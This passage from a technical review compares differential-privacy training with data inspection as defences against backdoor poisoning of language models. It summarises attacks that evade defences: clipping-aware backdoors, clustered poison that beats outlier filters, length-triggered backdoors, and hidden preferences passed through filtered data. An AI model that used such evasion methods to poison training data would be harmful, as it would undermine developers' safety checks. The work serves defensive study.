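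In this experiment, the gap must exist at least partly because the bound is loose. The learner's noise scatters the trained weights, so their average distance from any target stays above zero whatever the data. A better attack could have reduced that distance somewhat further, but not to a 60-trillionth of its starting value. This reasoning doesn't apply to backdoors, because a model can respond to a trigger across a wide range of weights, so scattering the weights may not stop the attack.

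The gap narrowed when Ma and colleagues raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5 with 100 altered points. The theorem's limit was already close to zero at 0.1, so the gap narrowed because there was less noise and the attacks were more successful, not because the bound became more accurate. They also compared four versions of their attack. The version that was generally most effective accounted for the learner's noise and estimated in advance which points would matter most. Simpler versions ignored the noise or chose points by their initial gradients.

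Their attacks also worked on real data. They altered the records of 100 of the 1,598 wines in a dataset of quality ratings, which substantially raised the prediction of a private model with ε = 1 for one of the worst wines. These learners add noise once and have convex losses, so the results provide little evidence of how large the gap would be for a neural network trained with DP-SGD.

### Attacks designed for clipping

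Almost all the results so far come from attackers who ignored the defence. Jagielski and colleagues showed how much that can matter. To measure how private DP-SGD is in practice, they built a backdoor attack that works with gradients short enough to survive clipping.

The method turns the definition of DP around. An auditor trains many models on clean data and many on the same data with k examples replaced by poisoned ones, then applies a test that tries to tell the two groups apart. Suppose the test flags a share p₁ of the poisoned models and a share p₀ of the clean ones. If δ is zero, group privacy says that p₁ can be at most e^(kε) times p₀, so

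ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀)/k

A successful test proves that the true ε is at least this large. The number of models limits how high a lower bound an audit can establish. Even if the test flags all 500 poisoned models and none of 500 clean ones, the auditor can be 99% confident only that p₁ is at least 98.9% and p₀ is at most 1.1%, which gives a lower bound on ε of about 4.5 for one changed example.

Clipping without noise comes with no privacy guarantee. An ordinary backdoor used against it on FashionMNIST gave a measured ε of at most 0.11, while the attack designed for clipping gave values 3.84 times as large on average across the FashionMNIST tests. Testing with the ordinary backdoor alone might therefore have made clipping seem almost perfectly private. On CIFAR-10, only the attack designed for clipping detected any privacy loss.

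The next table shows the new attack's results for small networks that distinguish T-shirts from trousers, with a cap of 1. In one version, every run starts from the same weights. In the other, each run starts from randomly drawn weights, as is usual.

| Proven ε | Measured ε, same starting weights | Measured ε, random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
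| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| None (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

The true ε lies between the measured and the proven value. When training runs start from the same weights, these values are mostly within a factor of eight of each other, which limits how much better DP-SGD can resist the worst single example than its proof guarantees. If the true ε were 0.75 instead of 4, the smallest attack that could reduce the attacker's expected cost tenfold would grow from one example to four. That would be little help to a developer who needs to withstand hundreds of poisoned examples.

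With random starting weights, the measured ε is much lower and hardly rises with the proven ε. The proofs don't account for this randomness because they have to hold for any starting point. The proven ε also doesn't depend on the size of the cap, since the noise scales with it. In the experiments, though, a lower cap usually gave a lower measured ε when the starting weights were random, probably because smaller steps leave more of the initial randomness in the finished model. All of these models had a training accuracy of 96% to 98%, so the extra protection barely reduced accuracy. Someone fine-tuning a public language model may not get this protection, because anyone can download the starting weights. The protection was also weaker on Purchase-100, where training was longer and the starting weights mattered less.

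Audits that use only naturally occurring examples can be far too reassuring. The planted examples in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* gave measured values 2.5 to 1,500 times as large as those from membership inference, in which someone guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with DP-SGD and found that membership inference was close to random guessing even at ε = 10, which guarantees almost nothing. However, the study planted no examples designed to leave a strong trace, and its fine-tuning method itself limits memorisation. When Noor and colleagues planted repeated email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of similar models, clipping without noise failed against 50 copies.

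### An attacker who anticipates the noise

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) tested their gradient-alignment attack against a defence based on DP-SGD. The attack altered 1% of CIFAR-10's training images to make a network misclassify one chosen image, and it succeeds about 90% of the time against ordinary training. The defence used a fixed cap of 1 and increasing amounts of noise. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

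They then let the attacker account for the same clipping and noise when preparing the images. This simple adjustment recovered part of the attack's success. The attacker had to know how much noise the developer would add, but the DP theorems also hold against an attacker who knows this.

The result is weaker evidence against bounding than it appears, because Geiping and colleagues clipped each batch's average gradient and not the gradient of each example. The noise therefore had no fixed relation to how much any one image could contribute. They justified focusing on noise by citing Hong and colleagues, who found that noise was what stopped attacks with several examples. But Hong and colleagues also found that clipping provided most of the protection against mislabelled pictures and single examples, and Geiping and colleagues' version left out per-example clipping.

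Per-example clipping may still not have stopped the attack. In Geiping and colleagues' tests without a defence, matching only the direction of the target gradient succeeded about 91% of the time, compared with 61% when the attack also tried to match its length. The attack therefore doesn't depend on long gradients, and 500 altered images are enough to put at least one in most batches.

### Loose proofs or weak attackers

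On one reading of these results, the proofs are loose. They allow the attacker to choose the worst possible gradient at every step, while a real attacker can influence gradients only through the data. The tightest accounting also assumes that someone sees the weights after every step, whereas a backdoor has to work in the finished model. Llama-3.2-3B's resistance to 67 corrupted examples fits this view, as does the effect of random starting weights, which the proofs leave out. If this reading is right, a developer can expect useful protection even at an ε where the proven guarantee looks meaningless.

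The other explanation is that the attacks were weak. Every strong result for DP-SGD against backdoors comes from testing it on a standard attack, usually one triggered by a rare word or phrase. Measured protection fell when Xu and colleagues chose better triggers, when Ma and colleagues accounted for the noise in their attack, and when Jagielski and colleagues designed their attack with clipping in mind. Attacks on other defences have a similar history, and failed attacks don't prove that no better one exists. Jagielski and colleagues compare their audits to cryptanalysis, in which repeated attempts to break a cipher inform the choice of cipher but cannot prove it secure.

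Both readings are probably partly right, because they concern different quantities. For a single worst-case example, the audits suggest that resistance could be up to perhaps four to eight times better than the proof guarantees when the starting weights are known. For dozens of ordinary backdoor examples, the gap between proven and observed resistance is much larger, but most of it could exist because attackers haven't tried to close it.

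An experiment could test whether bounded training resists attacks better than its proofs guarantee by giving attackers different powers over the same model. A standard attacker would insert familiar trigger examples. An adaptive attacker would design examples using knowledge of the cap, the noise level and the starting weights. A third attacker, more powerful than any real one, would submit gradients directly instead of examples, each in any direction and with any length up to the cap, C. For each attacker, researchers would increase the number of corrupted examples until the backdoor worked, then compare that number with the smallest number at which exact group accounting allows a backdoor.

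If the gradient attacker needed close to the theoretical minimum number of examples and the adaptive attacker needed 50 times as many, the proofs would be loose for data poisoning, and the extra protection would appear to be real. If the adaptive attacker needed only slightly more examples than the gradient attacker, the reassuring results from standard attacks would be little evidence of security. A large gap between the gradient attacker and the theoretical minimum would suggest that the accounting itself is loose.

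The experiment would also need to distinguish protection against attacks from the effect of poor learning. DP-SGD slows learning, and a model that has learned less overall has usually learned less of the backdoor too. Researchers could stop training an ordinary model early, when its accuracy matches the DP-SGD model's, and run the same attacks on both.

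## What bounding influence costs in accuracy, computation and rare knowledge

Clipping and noise limit the influence of clean examples as well as corrupted ones, so they reduce accuracy even if nobody attacks. For language models, the best evidence of how much comes from VaultGemma, which was trained entirely with DP-SGD. The table shows the percentages of correct answers that *VaultGemma* reports for this model, for Gemma 3 1B (an ordinary model of about the same size) and for the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights and came out in 2019.

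| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easier science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-C, harder science questions | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag, picking the likely next sentence | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
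| TriviaQA, recalling facts | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Most ARC questions have four options, so VaultGemma does only slightly better than guessing on the harder set. Always answering "yes" would score about 62% on BoolQ. The widest gap is on TriviaQA, where the model must supply a fact instead of choosing an answer. VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

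Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 belongs to a later generation, while VaultGemma used the data and most of the design of Gemma 2. However, the scores don't reflect VaultGemma's limit on input length. The developers cut the training sequences to 1,024 tokens so that they could use larger batches, and according to Google's model card, the model accepts inputs only up to that length.

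### Small models and huge batches

In DP-SGD, the noise in each entry of the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) set C to 1 and call σ/B the noise-batch ratio. This ratio is a better predictor than σ alone of how well a model learns.

Over all M weights, the noise has a length of about σC√M/B, while the average clipped gradient can't be much longer than C. For VaultGemma, with a billion weights and 518,000 sequences per batch, the noise is about 0.04C long. With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, it would be about 19C. A model can still learn when the noise is longer than the gradient, because the noise points in random directions and partly cancels over many steps, but it learns more slowly.

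The formula also shows why the noise harms large models more. A model with 100 times as many weights gets a noise vector ten times as long, but the cap on the gradient's length stays the same. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, analyse this layer by layer and point out that no learning rate can correct it, because the learning rate multiplies both the gradient and the noise. Their method instead reduces the work of finding good settings. It gives a small trial model the same ratio of noise to gradient as the large one, so the developer can tune the learning rate on the small model. They tested it on models up to the size of GPT-2.

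McKenna and colleagues measured the combined effect by training BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights and 18 levels of noise. From the results they derived scaling laws that predict a model's loss from its size, the noise and the length of training. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. The computation saved by using a smaller model goes to larger batches and more text.

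A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight. For differentially private training with ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, so the run needed roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Under the 20-token rule, the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights. Comparing VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size therefore understates the loss caused by the guarantee.

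More computation also eventually stops helping. A larger batch includes each example more often, so keeping the same privacy guarantee requires a larger σ. With text from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could require text from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

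Even with a guarantee as weak as ε = 1,000, the best number of tokens per weight was closer to the figure for ε = 1 than to the figure for ordinary training.

### Fine-tuning costs less, up to a point

The loss is often small when DP-SGD is used only for fine-tuning. Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks with long texts. They scored summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference.

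| Task | Ordinary training | ε = 9 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting BBC news articles (accuracy) | 95.2% | 96.3% | 94.1% |
| Answering HotpotQA questions (exact matches) | 61.1% | 61.4% | 61.4% |
| Summarising legislation (ROUGE-1) | 0.493 | 0.488 | 0.483 |

At ε = 0.7, however, accuracy on the news articles fell to 67%, and even that guarantee is weak against poisoning. With the δ of 0.00001 used for this task, μ is about 0.19 by the Gaussian measure, so about 23 corrupted examples could still raise an attack's success rate from 0.1% to 90%. Guaranteeing protection against hundreds of corrupted examples would take far more noise than this task can tolerate, unless the developer had much more data.

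A model can also score well on such tasks but fail to learn new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI, mostly on products that did not exist when GPT-J was pretrained. Each fine-tuned model then wrote articles on those topics, and a language model checked their claims against the originals.

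GPT-J got 32.9% of its claims right before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning with ε = 16 raised accuracy to 33.8%, about a fifth of that improvement, and with ε = 8 accuracy was 31.6%, no improvement. Perplexity would not have revealed the problem. On a second set of articles, about science, the private model often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but made more false claims. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had learned in pretraining.

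### Measuring every gradient

Ordinary training computes each layer's total gradient for the batch directly, without needing the gradient of any single example, and stores it in a table the size of the layer's weights. For a model with a billion weights at four bytes each, storing a separate gradient for every example would take 4 gigabytes per example, or 256 gigabytes for a batch of 64, while a large graphics processor has about 80 gigabytes of memory.

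Fast gradient clipping saves memory by finding the length of each example's gradient without storing the whole gradient. The program works backwards through the network one layer at a time, computing each example's gradient for that layer, recording its squared length and discarding it. The square root of the sum of an example's squared lengths is the length n of its full gradient. The program then multiplies each example's loss by min(1, C/n), where C is the maximum length allowed, and works backwards a second time. Scaling a loss scales its gradient by the same factor, so the second pass produces the sum of the clipped gradients without storing them separately.

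A variant called ghost clipping finds the lengths of the gradients without computing even one layer's gradients. It compares every token in a sequence with every other token, which takes two T × T tables for a sequence of T tokens. This saves a lot of memory on short texts. At 4,096 tokens, the saving disappears for an 8,192 × 2,048 layer of Llama-3.2-1B, because each table has as many entries as the layer has weights. At 100,000 tokens, the two tables would hold 20 billion numbers for each example.

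Ullah and colleagues' randomized clipping, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, estimates the gradient's length instead of calculating it exactly. The program multiplies a layer's gradient by a random matrix with only 32 columns, ordering the steps so that it never forms the full gradient. On average, the squared length of the product equals that of the gradient. For the 8,192 × 2,048 layer and 4,096 tokens, this cut peak memory by 39% and the arithmetic for finding lengths by 98%. In full fine-tuning at ε = 2 and ε = 9, the models scored about as well as with exact clipping.

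The method makes the cap approximate. When an estimate is too low, the program shortens the gradient too little and the example exceeds C. In the worst case, an estimate from 32 columns has a standard deviation of 25% of the true squared length. To preserve the privacy guarantee, the method adds more noise, raising σ from 4.07 to 4.35 for the news articles at ε = 0.7. The approximation matters for poisoning because a developer who clips without adding noise has no such compensation and loses the strict limit on each example's effect at each step.

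Clipping used to make training much slower. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), a run that took eight hours without privacy took about four days with it. Fast gradient clipping uses a second backward pass, which adds roughly two-thirds to the work of each step. In pretraining, the large batches now add more computation than clipping does. VaultGemma trained on 2,048 chips, each processing four sequences at a time, and repeated this 64 times for every training step.

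### A lone true example and a lone false one

A cap limits the influence of true and false examples equally, so the limits calculated for VaultGemma apply to knowledge as well as to backdoors. If 16 corrupted sequences can raise the chance of bad behaviour from one in 1,000 to only about 1%, then 16 true sequences can raise the chance of the model producing an equally unfamiliar fact no further. Enough noise to withstand 250 corrupted sequences would equally limit what the model learns from 250 true ones. The announcement of *VaultGemma* acknowledges that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence.

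Facts have an advantage if other training data support them. If a model would state a fact correctly in 30% of runs without the 16 sequences, adding them could raise that to as much as 59%. A false claim that fits what the model has already learned gets the same help, but an arbitrary trigger phrase doesn't, so the advantage protects better against backdoors than against plausible misinformation.

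Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact has to occur for a model to learn it. They invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes with a cap of 1.0. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in all.

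These thresholds don't apply to pretraining, because the batches held only 64 examples and the noise-batch ratio at ε = 13 was about 9,000 times VaultGemma's. But the thresholds suggest that noise, more than the cap, prevents a model from learning rare facts, which fits Noor and colleagues' results with planted email addresses and phone numbers. A developer who drops the noise therefore keeps more rare knowledge but gives up much of the protection.

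VaultGemma shows a similar loss at full scale. When Ramesh and colleagues had it write about science topics whose Wikipedia articles were created after 2020, 39.5% of its claims were correct. Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with the same training data but twice as many weights, scored 50.3%, and GPT-2, which could not have seen the articles, scored 39.1%.

### Why rare examples matter

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that many of the questions a model faces depend on rare knowledge. Real data often have a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that each occur only once or twice. If such cases make up 10% of both the training data and the questions, a model that can learn nothing from a single example may get most of that 10% wrong, even though each kind matters little on its own.

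By Feldman's definition, a model memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training with the example but would be unlikely to after training without it. DP limits how much including the example can change the probability of that prediction. With VaultGemma's approximate μ of 0.047, one sequence can change the probability of any outcome by at most about two percentage points.

Feldman and Zhang's *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) supports the theory with experiments. Image classifiers memorised outliers and mislabelled pictures, but also unusual pictures that significantly improved their accuracy on similar test images. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, explains that it's hard to keep only the useful ones because both kinds strongly affect the model's predictions on those same examples and differ only in whether they help with other cases. *Memorizing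 Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples can help a model with new combinations of features.

### Who loses accuracy

Groups with few training examples can lose far more accuracy than the average suggests. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained classifiers on handwritten digits after reducing the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary model recognised 97% of the 8s in the test set. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered this to 93%, and using both (ε = 6.23) lowered it to 77%. Accuracy on the digit 2, which kept all its examples, fell only from 99% to 98%. With just 50 training examples of the digit 8, the private model failed to learn it.

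A batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, and their gradients were long because the model was bad at them. When training used clipping and noise, the average length of these gradients rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes. Clipping them to a length of 1 therefore removed about 99% of their length, and the remainder was too small to stand out from the noise.

Private models also lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of 30,000 training pictures, and on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000.

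Later research confirmed the effect but found exceptions. In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 on the under-represented one. In two datasets about people, however, the minority did not always lose more accuracy. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues recount in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) that even a majority group can lose more if its gradients are longer on average.

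Demelius and colleagues also tested the claim that the inequality disappears when developers choose training settings specifically for private training. Doing so often improved the balance between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the inequality, and the result depended on the dataset and the measure. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) found that group size does not fully explain which groups suffer in private image generation. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that bias in a language model's probabilities can differ from bias in the text it writes, so developers have to measure both.

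### Bounding only what the developer distrusts

A developer can greatly reduce these drawbacks by pretraining normally and using DP-SGD only for data from less trusted sources, such as users' conversations. The fine-tuning results above show that the loss can then be small. *VaultGemma* criticises this approach because it leaves the pretraining data unprotected and can create a false sense of security. That criticism is about privacy, but it also applies to poisoning, so the approach suits a developer who pretrains on vetted text and helps much less when the pretraining data come from the open web.

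Different caps for different sources would be more flexible. Suppose untrusted examples have a cap of C, trusted ones have a cap of 10C, and the noise stays at σC. Changing an untrusted example still shifts the sum of gradients by at most C, so the guarantee against untrusted sources is as strong as before. A trusted example can have ten times as much influence, which lets the model learn a rare fact from fewer documents. However, trusted examples get a weaker privacy guarantee, and an attacker who gets into a trusted source also gains ten times as much influence. Demelius and colleagues describe a method that uses separate caps for a different purpose, giving each demographic group its own cap to make accuracy more equal.

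A developer could also leave rare facts out of the weights and have the model look them up in a collection of documents when it answers. That restores the knowledge, but the developer then has to protect the collection from corruption.

### The price of inspection

Inspection usually takes less computation than bounding influence. GraCeFul's filtering took about a sixth as long as the fine-tuning that followed. A detector that uses only the output layer's gradient mainly needs one forward pass per text, which takes about a third of the computation of an ordinary training pass. Inspecting VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens this way would take about a twelfth of the computation of its private run, which made roughly four passes over the data. A smaller scoring model would take even less, if its scores were still reliable.

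The other main drawback of inspection is false alarms, which can also affect rare material. But when an example is wrongly deleted, the model loses only what that example would have taught, whereas noise makes it harder to learn from every example.

### When the cost would be acceptable

Researchers could also repeat the 250-document experiment with bounded training to test whether bounding blocks poison more than it blocks knowledge. They would plant backdoors and harmless invented facts in equal numbers of documents. For each training method, they would record how many documents the model needs to learn a fact and how many to learn a backdoor.

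Suppose a model ordinarily learns a fact from 20 documents and a backdoor from 250. If bounding each document's influence raised those numbers to 40 and 10,000, the model would lose little knowledge and become much more secure. If it raised them to 800 and 10,000, both would be 40 times higher, and the protection would come entirely from slower learning.

The bounded model would also have to be nearly as accurate as an ordinary model trained on filtered data with the same total computation. A loss of no more than a point or two, both overall and for the worst-served group, would be easy to justify. Fine-tuning at ε = 2 already comes that close in overall accuracy on some tasks, but private pretraining leaves a gap of 28 points on TriviaQA, even against an ordinary model of the same size.

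## Whether inspection holds against poison made to look ordinary

Inspection avoids most of the losses that clipping and noise cause, but it can only remove poison that it detects. Researchers usually test filters on attacks not designed to evade them. A real attacker can read a filter's published code and choose examples that it scores as clean.

### Attacks on outlier filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied poison made to look ordinary in the training data of linear classifiers that sort emails, film reviews or images into two classes. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, and added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender then deleted the most anomalous 5% of each class by one of five rules. The sphere and slab rules measure distance from the class centres.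 The other three rules deleted examples that had a high loss, were far from their nearest neighbours, or fell outside the main patterns of variation in the data.

The same poison had to work against any rule the defender might choose. It raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks the researchers tried got past the rules.

The new attacks worked partly because they put the poison in a few tight clusters. Fifty near-copies of a strange email give one another the close neighbours that a single copy would lack. Fitting a cluster also lowers the classifier's total loss more than fitting a lone example does, so training reduces the loss on the copies. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common types of linear classifier, copies of just two poisoned examples, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set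 could, provided the filter's rule stays fixed and the examples it accepts in each class form a convex region. Deleting exact duplicates would help little, because the attacker can make each copy slightly different.

Some classifiers held up much better. Error barely rose when classifying handwritten 1s and 7s, and it rose from 1% to 8% when classifying dogs and fish. The attacker also needed to know the defender's model to beat the high-loss rule, which prevented much of the damage when the defender used a different loss function or trained for only one pass. The other four rules did not. These experiments covered only general damage to linear models, but *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes a similar criticism of later filters that search inside neural networks. Those filters also assume that poison lies far from clean data, and attackers can design poison that doesn't.

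### Triggers and traits that reading does not reveal

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) gave language models backdoors that are triggered by the length of the input. Any sufficiently long text triggers them, so the input need not contain an odd word or phrase. With 90 poisoned training examples, the attack success rate averaged 91%.

Three existing defences were tested against backdoors triggered by input length. ONION, which deletes out-of-place words, only lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.5% at its most aggressive setting, and did so by making some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor. BAIT, which searches a finished model for suspicious outputs, detected none of the backdoors. STRIP mixes an input with unrelated text and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. The mixing added about 60 tokens, which exposed the backdoor by pushing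 inputs of 65 to 70 tokens well past its 90-token threshold, but inputs of 25 to 34 tokens gave almost no signal.

All three defences examine inputs or the finished model, so these results don't show whether a filter could find the poison in the training data. The poisoned examples in the classification tests paired ordinary text with the attacker's label, which was often wrong. A program that compares each text with its label might flag these examples, although ordinary labelling mistakes would look the same. Wen and colleagues do not consider the backdoor undetectable. A tester who suspects that length is the trigger can give the model similar texts of different lengths and look for a sudden change in its output.

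Training data can also pass on a trait even when no single example shows it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs made up entirely of numbers and separators, then trained a second model on them. The second model became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. This effect is called subliminal learning.

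In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile in open models. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. In one test, a model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training. Without the instructions, it mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers, close to the original model's 8.9%.

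*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a more robust effect from ordinary questions and answers. A teacher model with hidden instructions to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, wrote short answers to everyday requests. The researchers deleted every answer that mentioned the target or detectably favoured it, then trained other models on the rest. The preference passed even between models from different developers. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on a Gemma model's answers, reached an attack success rate of 74% for Reagan, compared with zero after training on clean answers.

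None of the 11 defences tested consistently stopped the attack. They included a language model that was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked, and a defence that rewrote every answer in different words. A classifier trained on labelled samples of clean data and four kinds of poison identified the right category only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

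Data can carry a signal that no filter finds in single examples. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, for instance, no single toss reveals the bias, but in 40,000 tosses the expected surplus over a fair coin is 400 heads, four times the standard deviation. Comparing whole datasets might reveal such a bias, but deleting suspicious tosses one by one would not remove it. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend tracking where data come from, comparing whole datasets and auditing the finished model. Their audits sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the model showed the preference only after a password.

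The attacker in these experiments was unusually powerful, since every example in the main datasets was poisoned. In mixed datasets, the effect depended on the share of poison rather than the number of poisoned examples. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. The dependence on share suggests that a few hundred such examples in a large dataset would do little. The greater danger is a compromised model that writes much of a developer's training data, which per-example clipping doesn't stop either.

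None of the 11 defences used gradients. Some, such as spectral signatures, normally examine a network trained on the suspect data, but here they used a separate model's numerical summaries of the text. The results are therefore strong evidence against judging examples by their text, but much weaker evidence against methods that use the model being trained.

### What gradients can reveal

An example's gradient depends on the model's predictions as well as the example's content. A token to which the model assigned low probability can add a lot to the gradient, even if a reader would find it unremarkable.

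Gradients also have a direct connection to the attacker's goal. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on the answer the attacker wants. For a small plain gradient step, example i changes that loss by approximately

−η × (gᵢ · g_a) / B

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. If many small steps teach the model the attacker's answer, the training gradients must on balance line up with g_a at the steps where they do so. A detector that knew g_a could look for this alignment even in a list of numbers. Reddy and colleagues could make a similar comparison because they had samples of the unsafe responses they wanted to prevent. A developer who doesn't suspect that a model will come to favour a particular politician has no such gradient to compare.

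GradSentry avoids this problem because it only scores how evenly a gradient spreads over different directions, which doesn't require knowing the attacker's goal. Zhao and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knew its scoring method, the layer it examines and how it sets its threshold. The attacker tried to make poisoned gradients look more normal by extending the question with sentences that asked for a careful answer, and by starting the poisoned answer with the first 50% or 70% of the correct one, followed by the usual invitation to click a malicious link.

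Although this attacker knew the method, recall stayed at 100% in all eight tests, which covered two versions of the attack on four datasets. Attack success rates ranged from 66% to almost 100% without the filter and were zero with it.

However, the test left the trigger and the malicious text unchanged. Zhao and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to the malicious text, which dominates the gradient whatever surrounds it. An attacker who knows this would change that text first. Zhao and colleagues argue that any change that keeps a backdoor working also keeps its signature, but then acknowledge that a stronger attacker could design examples to lower the score. They did not test such an attacker, and they claim robustness only against the attack they tried.

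Poisoning a tenth of the data also made it easier for the filter to set its threshold. In the other tests, with no more than 5% poison and no adaptive attacker, F1 averaged only 82%, which corresponds to a precision of roughly 70%. With gradients from one middle layer, the scores were good enough for the best possible threshold to reach an F1 of 95%, but the automatic threshold flagged practically every example.

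Some poison would escape this score whatever the threshold. Very short answers always score low, so GradSentry could not find wrong one-token labels in a length-triggered attack. The score also does not depend on which way a gradient points. Reversing a gradient leaves its singular values unchanged, so two examples with exactly opposite gradients get the same score. An attack like Witches' Brew, which aligns the gradients of correctly labelled examples, might therefore not change the score.

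### Using a cap to expose poison

Using both defences may achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, because clipping can force an attacker to use more poisoned examples, which can make the poison easier to find. Suppose, as before, that a detector catches every poisoned document and wrongly flags 0.1% of 100 million clean ones. With 250 poisoned documents, someone who reads 100 flagged documents at random has about a 22% chance of seeing any poison. If clipping forces the attacker to use 10,000, about one flagged document in 11 is poisoned, and the reader is almost certain to find some.

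This argument assumes that each poisoned document has some chance of being flagged. Clustered poison can look more normal as more of it is added, and the 11 defences failed against datasets made entirely of poison. Reducing each example's influence by other means can also help an attacker. Koh and colleagues varied regularization, a penalty on large weights that makes a model less sensitive to single examples. When the sphere rule filtered the data, stronger regularization generally increased the error the attacks caused, because the classifier became less able to fit both the poison and the clean data. With the high-loss rule, stronger regularization sometimes helped the defender.

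Clipping and noise can also create the signal a filter uses. In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, Du, Jia and Song (2019) reasoned that a model trained this way fits rare examples poorly, so a high loss should expose them. They inverted four pixels in the corner of some handwritten digits, relabeled each as the next digit, and trained classifiers with a clipping cap of 1. The table gives their detection scores, which average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about the fraction of examples that were poisoned.

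| Poisoned share | Detection, ordinary training | Detection, clipping only | Detection, clipping and slight noise (σ = 0.05) | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, clipping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 47.9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 27.0% | 92.1% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 14.9% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 0.3% |

Once ordinary training has taught a model the backdoor, the model predicts the attacker's labels, so the loss on poisoned examples is low and they are hard to detect. Clipping kept the model from learning the backdoor, so the loss stayed high. Clipping provided most of the improvement in detection, and noise added little. Noise mattered more in another experiment, in which pictures of letters made up 10% of a set of digits. Clipping alone raised the detection score from 72% to 78%, and heavy noise (σ = 10) raised it to 97%.

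Du and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much higher the loss on an outlier should be. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, n normal examples and c outliers in the training data, the expected difference is, with probability at least 1 − γ, no smaller than

T − 2 × [ξ + (e^ε − 1 + δ) × √(n × ln(2/γ)/2) + e^(cε) − 1 + c × e^(cε) × δ]

Here T is the difference under an ideal model, and ξ measures how far private training falls short of that model. Adding noise lowers ε but raises ξ, so too little or too much noise can weaken detection. More outliers require a smaller ε. The formula explains these tendencies but guarantees little in practice. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is about 333. Since T cannot exceed 1, the limit is then above zero only if ε is less than about 0.0015.

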